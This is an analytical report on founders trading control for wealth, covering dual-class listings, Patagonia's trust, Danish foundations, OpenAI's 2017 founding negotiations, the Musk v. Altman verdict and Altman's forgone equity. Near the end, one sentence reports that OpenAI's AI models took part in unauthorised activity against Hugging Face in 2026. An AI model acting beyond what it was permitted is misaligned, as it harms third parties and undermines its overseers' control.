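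SpaceX is the most useful comparison because it listed in the same year as Anthropic. According to investingLive (2026), the filing of 20 May showed that Musk held 12.3 percent of the one-vote shares, 93.6 percent of the ten-vote shares and 85.1 percent of all votes. Those percentages imply that he owned about half of all shares in the two classes. Fortune (2026) instead gave 42 percent of the equity and 79 percent of the votes. It also reported that only holders of the ten-vote shares could remove him as chief executive, chair or director, so in practice he could not be removed unless he voted for it.

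Terms like these have become common. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had dual-class shares, compared with 3 of 61 in 2004, the year Google listed. Across all industries, 37 of the 90 companies that listed in 2025 had them. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) found a similar trend in its own data, where the share of American listings with unequal voting rights rose from about 10 percent in 2000 to about 35 percent in 2025. The recent growth was mostly among venture-backed technology companies run by their founders.

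Founders probably get these terms because they can bargain for them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021) suggests that founders can negotiate for more control when capital is plentiful. Founder-controlled companies with dual-class shares made up 18 percent of all listings from 2017 to 2019.

Critics say that extra votes make founders less accountable, while supporters say the votes let them plan for the long term. Investors in dual-class companies do not seem to have suffered much on average. Ritter found that dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks by 18.6 percentage points over their first three years, while single-class ones trailed them by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that the extra votes helped, because the founders of the most sought-after companies can most easily insist on them. Adams and Ferreira consider the research on the value of dual-class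 shares inconclusive, and found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class firms stay in office longer.

A founder whose company investors badly want can therefore expect to keep control when it goes public without giving up much in return. If he lets someone else choose most of the board, he is probably giving up control he could have kept.

### Choosing between wealth and control

The founder of an ordinary young company is in a weaker position, and may have to give up control to get rich. *The founder's dilemma* (Wasserman, 2008) describes this as a choice between being "rich" and being "king". To attract the best investors, co-founders and executives, founders must offer them equity and a say in decisions. Founders who refuse may keep control, but of a much smaller company.

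Wasserman tested this in a 2017 paper on the 6,130 start-ups, all in technology or the life sciences, using surveys from 2005 to 2012. He gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if insiders held most of the board seats. He then compared this control score with investors' valuation of the company at its latest funding round. About half of the companies had answered more than one survey, so he could compare each of these with itself at different times, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in quality between companies.

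He reports that each extra point of founder control lowered a company's value by 17.1 percent when he compared companies with themselves, and by 22.0 percent when he used all the companies. These figures slightly overstate the drop. His model uses logarithms, and its coefficients of 0.158 and 0.199 mean that value rises by 17 to 22 percent when a founder gives up a point of control, but falls by about 15 to 18 percent when a founder gains one. The relationship was absent in companies up to two years old and clear from the third year onwards.

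The direction of causation is less certain. Giving up control may bring in people who make the company more valuable, but a company that already looks valuable also attracts investors who can demand control. Comparing the same company across surveys does not rule this out, because its prospects may improve between them.

A more valuable company does not necessarily make its founder richer, either. If giving up a point of control also means giving up a fifth of his equity, a rise of 17 to 22 percent in the company's value leaves the founder's stake worth 2 to 6 percent less. But in a talk, *Founder's Dilemmas*, Wasserman reported that founders who had kept both the top job and control of the board owned stakes worth only 52 percent as much, on average, as those of founders who had given up both. Some of this gap may exist because better companies attract stronger investors, but it is large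 enough to make giving up control look sensible for a founder who mainly wants money.

Giving investors control of a board is therefore poor evidence of altruism. Altman may have made his choice out of altruism or because he valued control more than money, although a founder determined to keep control would be unlikely to have accepted a board that could fire him.

### Giving control to people who did not invest

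A few founders have passed control to a body with no investors behind it. In September 2022 the family of Yvon Chouinard, founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, transferred all of its shares in the company to two new organisations. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting stock, 2 percent of the total. The Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that works on the environmental crisis, received the other 98 percent, which had no votes. Fortune (2022) put Patagonia's value at around $3 billion. The company expected to pay the nonprofit about $100 million a year in dividends. In a letter Patagonia published, Chouinard wrote that he had considered selling the company or listing it, but feared that a buyer might abandon its values and that the stock market would push it towards short-term gains.

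The Chouinard family gave up the money from Patagonia much more completely than control of the company. Patagonia's *Kicking off its next 50 years* (2022) explains that the family would keep its board seats and guide the trust, which elects the board. Transformative Private Law criticizes this arrangement, saying that the family fully controls the trust and that the transfer of the 98 percent was tax free.

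Even so, the family would struggle to take Patagonia back. It no longer owns shares it could sell, and the nonprofit spends the dividends on its own mission. The trust must approve changes to the company's charter, and its trustees have to follow its stated purpose. The Race to the Bottom's *Patagonia Founder Preserving Company Values, Protecting Nature, and Setting Precedent* (2022) notes that thirty American states have adopted a model law that permits trusts of this kind. The Chouinards can still influence how the trustees interpret the trust's purpose, but they cannot keep the proceeds if they change their minds.

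Denmark has much longer experience with industrial foundations, which are nonprofits that own controlling stakes in businesses. It has more than 1,300 foundations, about 400 of which are economically significant because they own companies, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*. Foundations control the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

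Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, found that foundation ownership was much more stable than other kinds of ownership, and that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and had higher survival rates. Foundation ownership may have helped, but founders rarely set up a foundation to own a failing business, so the companies were probably stronger than average to begin with. Low turnover among managers could reflect patience or a board that is too forgiving. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) warns that foundation ownership works only with good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

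Danish foundations are hard to undo because nobody owns them, so a founder who has second thoughts has no shares to vote or sell. The boards usually choose their own successors, the law permanently separates a foundation's assets from its founder, and a public authority must approve important changes to its charter. Anthropic's trust is easier to change because stockholders can do so with a large enough vote.

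Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* places OpenAI alongside Patagonia as American examples of nonprofit control, a structure long familiar in Europe. But Patagonia's founder, Yvon Chouinard, gave up ownership almost 50 years after he started the company, when he was nearly 84 and could leave his family in charge. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted their structures while they were young and still needed billions of dollars from investors, who would normally have expected board seats in return.

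At most start-ups, control goes to investors who have paid for it, and at SpaceX the founder kept it. OpenAI and Anthropic instead gave much of it to people who mostly had no financial stake and had not paid for it, so Wasserman's explanation that founders trade control for wealth does not fit them well. A selfish founder could still have given up control to win other people's trust, the motive that Glaeser and Shleifer describe.

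## What OpenAI's founders wrote privately about equity and control, 2015 to 2019

In the autumn of 2017, OpenAI's founders nearly set up a company in which Musk would have been chief executive, with at least half the equity and an initial majority on the board. Their letters from that time and the private notes of Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, became public after Musk sued OpenAI in 2024.

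Brockman's notes are better evidence of intent than the letters, because he was not trying to persuade anyone when he wrote them, whereas the letters passed between people who were bargaining with one another. Both sides in the lawsuit also chose what to publish. OpenAI (2024) released letters showing that Musk had wanted a for-profit company, while Musk's lawyers quoted the most damaging lines of the notes. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) is a useful check on both, because it sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

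### A nonprofit with an end date

On 20 November 2015, Altman described his plan for OpenAI to Musk. He, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board of a Delaware nonprofit, and the board would elect two outsiders to join them. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity, though the founders would hold three of the board's five seats.

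Musk replied the same day that the structure didn't seem optimal. He thought an ordinary company with "a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better, and he disliked combining a nonprofit salary with stock in YC, the start-up investment firm that Altman then ran. The founders chose a nonprofit anyway. Gonzalez Rogers recounts that they agreed it would not be "organized for the private gain of any person". Musk gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020.

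By the summer of 2017 the founders doubted that donations would be enough. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work, and Sutskever estimated on 12 July that this would take up to $10 billion of hardware. The next day Brockman reported Musk's view that a nonprofit had been right at the start but might not be any longer, and added that he and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July Brockman proposed that OpenAI, then 19 months old, be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and later a government project.

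### What Musk asked for

Talks on the new company began after 11 August, when an OpenAI system beat leading players of the video game Dota and Musk called the win "the triggering event". Musk and Altman had different plans and competed for the support of the other two. TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Musk gave each of his co-founders a Tesla shortly before a meeting in late August, and that Brockman took this as an attempt to win their favor.

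Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, wrote to Brockman on 4 September that Musk seemed "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50 and 60 percent of the equity. By OpenAI's account, Musk said he did not care about equity for himself but needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. For a stake that size to be worth $80 billion, OpenAI, which had 55 employees at the time, would have had to be worth between $133 billion and $160 billion. This was speculative, but it weakens the claim that nobody in those years could have imagined what OpenAI equity might be worth.

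Musk set out his terms for the board in an email on 13 September. He would appoint four directors, and ordinary shareholders would elect three, who in practice would be Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or, more probably, 16 members. On a board of 16, his four directors would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

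Under Musk's rule for adding directors, his promise to give up control depended on his continuing to want to. All but one of the existing directors had to agree to each new member, so any two could block a candidate. Musk's four appointees could therefore have stopped the board from growing and kept their four-to-three majority indefinitely. Musk may not have planned this. He told the others that a single vote is almost never pivotal on a board of good, smart people, and that he should probably lose if everyone else was truly against him.

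Musk also said he would need to be chief executive. On 15 September his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies to house the new business.

### "Honest Thoughts"

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk they wanted to work with him so much that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves "easily firable". But they said his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and they feared he would keep it "despite current intent to the contrary". As evidence, they cited his wish to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he had said he hated the job.

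Musk had told two of his fellow founders that their power to walk out protected them. They disagreed, because a company close to building AGI would matter far more than any person who left it. They distinguished between Musk being sincere and Musk being bound. They were prepared to believe what he said about his intentions, but still thought it a bad idea to let him become a dictator if he chose to. They wrote that the founders could create some other structure, but didn't say what it would be.

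They told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him, and that his stated reasons for wanting it had changed. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and how it connected to his "political goals". In the same email they credited him with standing his ground over who would control AGI when they had been ready to ignore the problem. Neither his resistance to one man's control of the company nor his wish to be its chief executive suggests that he was after money, so his later refusal of equity may have been an easier sacrifice than it looks.

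The two also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions, and that they had not pressed Musk on control because they thought their own equity was good enough.

Musk replied the same day that he had had enough. He said the others could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they had made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI later said that the founders rejected Musk's terms. The emails suggest a less decisive end, in which Brockman and Sutskever raised objections and asked to meet that day, and Musk withdrew the offer. In both accounts, Musk wanted more control than the others thought they could safely give him.

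### What Brockman wrote about money

Brockman's notes from the same month are blunter than the email. He asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms "nukes two things," the founders' ability to choose and the economics.

Brockman therefore had two reasons to turn Musk down, and only one was about the future of humanity. That concern may still have been sincere, but a founder who wanted a larger stake would also have rejected Musk's terms, so the rejection is weaker evidence of principle than "Honest Thoughts" alone suggests. Brockman later acquired a stake worth nearly $30 billion.

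The most disputed notes date from 6 November 2017, after Altman and Brockman had both assured Musk that they wanted to continue with the nonprofit. In them, Brockman recorded a conversation among the three remaining founders. Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp", their term for a public benefit corporation, but said he could be happy in a nonprofit. According to the notes, Altman said he cared most that the other two were motivated, and if the nonprofit would not make them happy, "let's figure out the b-corp". After a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman concluded that "we truly want the b-corp".

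He then considered what to tell Musk and wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He could not see OpenAI becoming a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", in which Musk would "correctly" say that they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him. He added that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later, he wrote under the heading "our plan" that "it would be nice to be making the ...".

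Musk's lawyers presented these lines as proof that Brockman was hiding a plan. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) instead ties them to a request from Musk, who had asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for a period and promising not to recruit colleagues if they left. The two men feared being stuck in a nonprofit that could not raise enough money while Musk built a competitor at Tesla. According to OpenAI, Brockman thought it would be dishonest to accept those terms and then set up a company, so he and Sutskever never accepted them.

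OpenAI's explanation fits the line about a lie quite well, since Brockman was listing things he could not truthfully say, but it fits the word "correctly" less well. Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read the notes as evidence of intent to deceive, given the assurances Musk had already received. But she was deciding only whether the case should go to trial, which required her to view the evidence in the light most favorable to Musk.

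In the same notes, Brockman ranked a public benefit corporation with "appropriate control structure" first, a nonprofit with lots of funding second, and quitting to start something new third. He preferred the nonprofit to joining Tesla, which Musk was now urging them to do.

### From the failed talks to the 2019 company

On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that night, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground", and said that to keep it they must "try our best to remain a non-profit". Musk had also used the phrase "moral high ground" on a call the previous September, when he said that they must not lose it by becoming a company.

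Both men saw that looking unselfish was useful to OpenAI, which is the benefit that the self-interested entrepreneurs Glaeser and Shleifer describe want from nonprofit status. Brockman wrote in the same email that OpenAI lost people almost entirely over pay, and a group that could not match other offers needed some other way to attract them. His email also gave a moral reason for the nonprofit, that OpenAI's duty should be to humanity, so it does not show that he valued the nonprofit only because it was useful.

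Musk left the board on 20 February 2018. A few weeks later, according to Gonzalez Rogers, Altman shared plans with Microsoft for "a new commercial venture". Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. Altman sent Musk a term sheet for the for-profit arm on 31 August 2018 and a draft of the announcement on 6 March 2019. Musk answered neither, but when the news came out he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the arm.

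The draft announcement came with a note from Altman that investors knew "they should never expect a profit". But the cap on their returns was so high that more than $250 billion would be paid out before the nonprofit received what was left. OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new arm. The judge had no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the size of the cap or the transfer. The nonprofit still had control, but little of the old organisation remained inside it, so its influence depended almost entirely on what its board was willing to do.

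### Was the nonprofit provisional?

By late 2017 the founders did not see the nonprofit as permanent. Brockman had given it an end date in July, he and Sutskever preferred a company in November, and Altman would accept whichever structure kept Brockman and Sutskever working. "Try our best" is also a much weaker promise than "we will". On this reading, OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit in 2015 because it suited a small research group, and the profit-making arm of 2019 was a delayed version of what they had wanted since 2017. Musk fits this pattern too, since he doubted the nonprofit in 2015 and registered a company to replace it two years later.

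But people consider many things in private that they never do, and the founders acted with more restraint than some of their writing showed. They could have accepted Musk's backing on his terms, or quit and started a company with no nonprofit above it, an option Brockman ranked last. Instead they tried to raise donations, and in 2019 they left the nonprofit's board in charge and limited how many of its directors could hold stakes. Altman told Musk in October 2022 that the structure also let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety".

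Both readings fit the evidence, because one is about the organisation's form and the other is about who controls it. Within two years, the founders were ready to drop the nonprofit form. They were much more consistent in opposing control by one person, at least when that person was Musk. There is less evidence that they wanted a constraint they could not later loosen. In February 2022 Altman shared with Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI, partly to remove the nonprofit from "formal control". The plan is not evidence of what he intended in 2019, but by 2022 he was treating even the nonprofit's control as open to change. OpenAI kept that control in its 2025 restructuring.

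### Musk v. Altman

Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

Musk's main claim was breach of a charitable trust, which under California law requires an intention to create a trust, some property, and a charitable purpose. A gift to a charity can create such a trust only if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, rather than for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI (2025) argued in a court filing that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce.

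Gonzalez Rogers never settled this. When she refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring, she wrote that the existence of a trust "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she found a genuine dispute over whether Musk had attached his two conditions, and left it for trial. But she rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor like Musk had no right to sue. If other courts follow her, people who give money to found a nonprofit may be able to enforce its promises instead of relying on an attorney general.

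When the trial began in late April 2026, Musk's remaining claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Fortune, 2026). The case no longer included his fraud claim, which depended directly on whether the assurances of 2017 were lies. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that his donations had no conditions attached. Musk said he did not understand the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no conclusive evidence among the documents and said the case depended on which man to believe.

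The jury did not have to choose between them, because on 18 May 2026 its nine members found unanimously, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* explains that the limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk filed in August 2024, so the harm he alleged had to fall after August 2021 for the charitable trust claim and after August 2022 for the unjust enrichment claim. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims as "untimely".

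The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time and never reached the allegations. The verdict therefore leaves open whether the founding promises were binding and whether the founders broke them. It does show how hard such promises are to enforce after a gradual change. OpenAI had pointed to the 2018 term sheet and the 2019 announcement as early warnings to Musk. A donor who waits to see whether each small step breaks the promise may run out of time to sue.

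Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI took a separate trade-secrets case against OpenAI to the same court that summer, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The advisory jury could matter in any appeal over the founding promises. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law for *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI also remained, and on 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed another federal judge to mediate them and every other claim that had not reached final judgment.

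## Sam Altman's lack of OpenAI equity

Musk's lawsuit forced Brockman and Altman to testify about what they own. On 4 May 2026 Brockman disclosed that his OpenAI stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had put none of his own money into the company, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). Eight days later Altman confirmed that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he used to run. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly said he has no direct stake.

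### From the first shares to the Senate

OpenAI had no equity to offer until it planned its for-profit arm. Daily Tribune's *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that he received his stake in 2018, when commercial success was still uncertain, and that he took no part in the board's vote on it. OpenAI launched the arm in March 2019, and Altman became chief executive that year without a stake.

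Brockman said at the DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026 that he had urged Altman to take equity in OpenAI. "I said to him he should take equity. And I advocated for it," NDTV Profit quotes him as saying. He called it one of the few things they had disagreed about, and Altman accepted this account. It matters because Altman sacrificed equity only if he could have had it. The two men were speaking about seven years after the event, and both of them look good in the story, but it would have been odd for OpenAI to give equity to Brockman and refuse it to its chief executive.

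In an interview that Dina reported, Altman calls the Y Combinator interest "this tiny, tiny sliver of exposure". Even if the sliver were only one ten-thousandth of OpenAI, it would have been worth about $85 million at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion.

Altman did not mention this interest when he testified to the Senate in 2023. "I have no equity in OpenAI," he told Senator John Kennedy, adding that he was paid enough for health insurance. Kennedy answered, "You need a lawyer," according to iwirednews' *Memes on his phone! Sam Altmans trial testimony takes a turn* (2026). Tech Brew's *altmans day in court* describes how Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used the exchange three years later to suggest that Altman had misled the Senate. Altman's answer was accurate about shares in his own name, but it left out the fund. He could have briefly disclosed that interest and still seemed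 unusually unselfish.

### The 7 percent stake

In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering giving Altman 7 percent of the company. OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $150 billion, so the stake would have been worth about $10 billion. At a meeting that month, Altman told employees there was no plan to give him a "giant equity stake", and said of equity in general, "There are no current plans here". *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) treats his remarks as contradicting the reports.

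Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, confirmed that directors had discussed whether paying Altman in equity would help the company and its mission, although they had not discussed specific figures or made a decision. Altman could therefore have been truthful in saying there were no current plans for a grant, even while the board was discussing one. Taylor's statement also shows that the directors thought they were free to make a grant.

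Altman received no equity in the restructuring of October 2025, when investors and employees received regular shares. He still had none in February 2026, and his pay for 2024 was $76,001, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. OpenAI's average employee received about 20 times that amount in stock alone in 2025.

There is no sign of a grant since then. Altman said again in October and November 2026 that he had no direct stake. HotNews.ro's *Confesiunea rară a lui Sam Altman* (in Romanian) reports that Forbes estimated his wealth at $3.1 billion in late November. The estimate was the same in February, although OpenAI's value rose by about half in between. Forbes can miss a private grant, but 7 percent of OpenAI would have made Altman's fortune many times larger.

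### How Altman has explained it

Altman told senators in 2023 that he did the job because he loved it. He later gave a more practical reason for having no equity, which was that OpenAI's board needed disinterested members.

This practical reason only partly explains Altman's choice. OpenAI let a minority of its directors hold stakes, and Brockman had both a stake and a board seat. Altman could have had both too if enough other directors had no shares or options. Otherwise, he could have taken shares and given up his seat. Going without equity let him stay on the board as a disinterested director, which suggests he preferred influence to money.

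By the autumn of 2026, Altman was calling his refusal of equity a mistake. In the interview that Dina reported, he said that most people do not think about the world in the way that led him to refuse it, and that going without it had destroyed trust. He said he used to be very motivated by money but there was no more "stuff" he wanted. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true", then talked about having the most interesting and impactful job in the world and leaving a mark. Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026, in Spanish) reports that he told the Indian podcaster Raj Shamani in November that he had refused equity for what seemed good reasons at the time, but that it had confused people because it was so far from why founders usually start companies.

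These explanations are compatible, because Altman could love his job, want to stay on the board and later regret how the arrangement looked. But his regret shows why refusing equity failed as a signal. Observers could see that he did not want money from OpenAI, and many concluded that he must want something worse, whereas a modest stake would have given him an ordinary motive that they could believe.

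Altman's regret does not show whether he refused equity to win trust. A founder who wanted only a reputation for being trustworthy would be disappointed not to get it, but a sincere founder who felt misunderstood would be disappointed too.

It is also harder for him to correct the mistake now. A small stake in 2019 would have attracted little attention, but a grant in 2026 could be worth tens of billions of dollars and would seem to confirm his critics' suspicions. His statements that he has no equity therefore constrain him a little, though he may not have intended them to. But repeatedly calling the refusal a mistake could make a future grant easier to defend.

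### What the stake would be worth now

The usual way to price Altman's sacrifice is to take the 7 percent from the 2024 reports and apply OpenAI's latest valuation.

| Date | OpenAI's value | 7 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $150 billion | $10.5 billion |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $35 billion |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | $59.6 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $87.5 billion |

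The October 2025 value comes from Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* (in Swedish), and the November 2026 value from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. OpenAI had hoped for a $1.4 trillion valuation in that round but scaled back when AI shares fell.

These amounts are somewhat too high for a stake Altman had received earlier, because new investors would have diluted it. The $852 billion valuation includes the $122 billion that investors committed in March 2026, so they bought about 14 percent of the company. A 7 percent stake would have shrunk to 6 percent, worth $51 billion. Earlier rounds would have reduced the stake further.

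Brockman's holding is a better guide to what Altman gave up, because Brockman was a founder who accepted equity. His stake of nearly $30 billion is about 3.5 percent of OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. If Altman turned down a similar stake, he gave up around $30 billion at that valuation and perhaps $44 billion at the November one. He might well have received more because he was chief executive, so a range of $30 billion to $60 billion at the March valuation seems fair.

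Altman might not have kept all of that. In 2024 he signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half of his wealth during his life or in his will. If he kept the promise, at least $30 billion of a $60 billion stake would have gone to charity, though he would still have had the influence that comes with deciding where it went.

### What it looked worth in 2019

The price of OpenAI equity in 2019 is better evidence of Altman's intentions, but it can only be roughly estimated. OpenAI had no meaningful commercial valuation when it handed out its early equity, according to The Tech Portal's *Greg Brockman testifies his OpenAI stake is worth nearly $30Bn* (2026).

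Microsoft's investment of $1 billion in July 2019 offers one way to estimate what the stakes were worth. If OpenAI was worth between $1 billion and $5 billion before the investment, Microsoft would have received between a sixth and a half of the equity in an ordinary company. That range covers most deals that a laboratory in need of cash might have accepted. On that assumption, 7 percent was worth between $70 million and $350 million, and Brockman's 3.5 percent was worth between $35 million and $175 million. The true value was probably towards the lower end in March, when OpenAI had not yet secured Microsoft's money.

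The cap on returns limited how much the stake could grow. If the first investors' limit of 100 times had applied to Altman's shares, a stake worth $200 million in 2019 could have paid at most $20 billion. The $60 billion in the headlines became possible only because OpenAI removed the caps six years later, which Altman could not have counted on in 2019.

By the logarithmic formula for how much money matters to a rich person, someone with $3.1 billion who goes without another $60 billion loses ln(63.1 / 3.1), or about 3.0 units. If Altman had $500 million in 2019, and the stake had a 1 percent chance of paying $20 billion and was otherwise worthless, he would have lost ln(20.5 / 0.5) / 100, or about 0.04 units, by refusing it. Both his wealth and the odds are guesses, but even if each is wrong by a factor of five, the sacrifice looked far smaller in advance than it does now.

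Altman may have thought the odds were better than these. In 2017, Brockman had asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, and Musk had wanted $80 billion for Mars. Altman had also argued over equity. He testified that he was frustrated because Musk's proposed split did not reflect the work he and the other founders had done, and that he wanted to stand up for Brockman and Sutskever. So he knew in 2019 that OpenAI equity could become valuable, even if he did not expect it to.

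Altman's gifts to OpenAI are better evidence of his early commitment than his refusal of shares whose value nobody knew, because he knew roughly what the gifts would cost him when he made them. He told the jury that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started, and then gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held. OpenAI itself had no equity at first, so these were presumably interests in other companies or funds. The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* reports that in 2017 he also gave Brockman a $10 million share of his family office, the firm that manages his investments.

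They were not pure sacrifices, though. Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, warned him that the family-office stake would give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam". When Musk's lawyers asked Brockman in court whether he was loyal to Altman, he said he didn't know he would put it quite like that.

### What the refusal reveals, and what it leaves open

Altman's refusal of equity in 2019 is only modest evidence that he put the mission first, because even an uncommitted founder could have expected to lose little money by refusing, especially one with other investments. But wealth can't be the whole explanation. Musk was much richer than Altman in 2017 and still wanted most of the equity. Altman recalled that Musk once demanded 90 percent, according to Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026). Rich founders seldom turn down shares in their own companies,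 so the refusal suggests that Altman cared less about money than most of them.

The years since 2024 may be stronger evidence, because by then everyone could see what the shares were worth. Altman had brought the company from near-obscurity to a $150 billion valuation, and the board was openly discussing an equity grant, so he could have pressed hard for one. He may have declined it, the board may have decided against it, or both may have feared the publicity during the restructuring. His lack of equity reveals much about his commitment only if he made the decision himself.

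Refusing equity also did not reduce Altman's control. A founder without shares in an ordinary company has no votes and may lose fights with investors, but shares in OpenAI's for-profit arm would not have let Altman elect the directors, because the nonprofit's board chose them.

Altman kept his power at OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that by the time of the trial he was chief executive of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees. When Molo asked whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line, Altman avoided answering at first, but eventually said he had "no present intent" to. He also testified that after the board fired him in 2023, he agreed to return only if it made way for a stable new one that "would work with me".

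In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever asked Altman how AGI was connected to his "political goals". He later said in court that he had been thinking of running for governor of California. That ambition is not sinister, but it could make running an important AI laboratory without getting rich from it quite attractive.

The refusal did not rule out a later grant either. In October 2025 the Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion. If the company had issued new shares to give Altman 7 percent, the Foundation's stake would have lost 7 percent of its value, or about $9 billion. The Foundation therefore had a financial reason to object, as well as the power to appoint the company's directors. This offers some protection, but Altman runs the Foundation too, and its board might decide that keeping him is worth $9 billion.

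### The case for giving a chief executive shares

Altman and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees at a September 2024 meeting that Altman's lack of equity concerned investors. Investors usually want a chief executive to own shares so that he loses money when they do. Without shares, he may spend the company's cash on projects that interest him, or leave when the work gets difficult.

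The natural reply is that OpenAI was supposed to have a leader who would not always do what was best for investors. If a model looked profitable but unsafe, and delaying it cut the value of an $852 billion company by a tenth, a chief executive who owned 7 percent would lose about $6 billion. Altman would lose almost nothing. He also said in the Vanity Fair interview that OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could, and slower growth would have little effect on his own wealth.

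Owning shares could also make a chief executive more cautious. An accident that led to lawsuits or a ban would cost a large shareholder billions, but Altman, without a large stake, would avoid most of that loss. However, shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, and the harm to everyone else may exceed that. Equity therefore gives a chief executive good reason to avoid scandals that would damage the company, but too little reason to avoid a small risk of a much worse disaster.

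Altman rejects the idea that he is less committed without shares. He said at the DealBook Summit that nobody could look at his life and deny his "absolute commitment to the pain and suffering of running this company". OpenAI's growth supports his claim, because he has run the company like someone who wants it to succeed.

Brockman is a rough comparison for Altman, because he helps run the same company but has a stake of nearly $30 billion. If equity strongly shaped their decisions, they might disagree about slowing down, but they have shown little sign of this in public. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that Brockman said at the summit that OpenAI had moved 25 percent of its production engineers to security work around August 2026, after its AI models took part in unauthorised activity against the AI company Hugging Face the month before.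 Altman and Brockman may have had little choice after such a serious incident.

Investors accepted a chief executive who owned no shares. About 18 months after Altman and Friar relayed investors' concern, investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI, even though Altman still had no direct stake.

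## Altman's outside investments and other indirect benefits

Altman can make money from OpenAI's growth without owning its shares, because he has stakes in companies that do business with it. In May 2026 Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had dealt with OpenAI. His stakes in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

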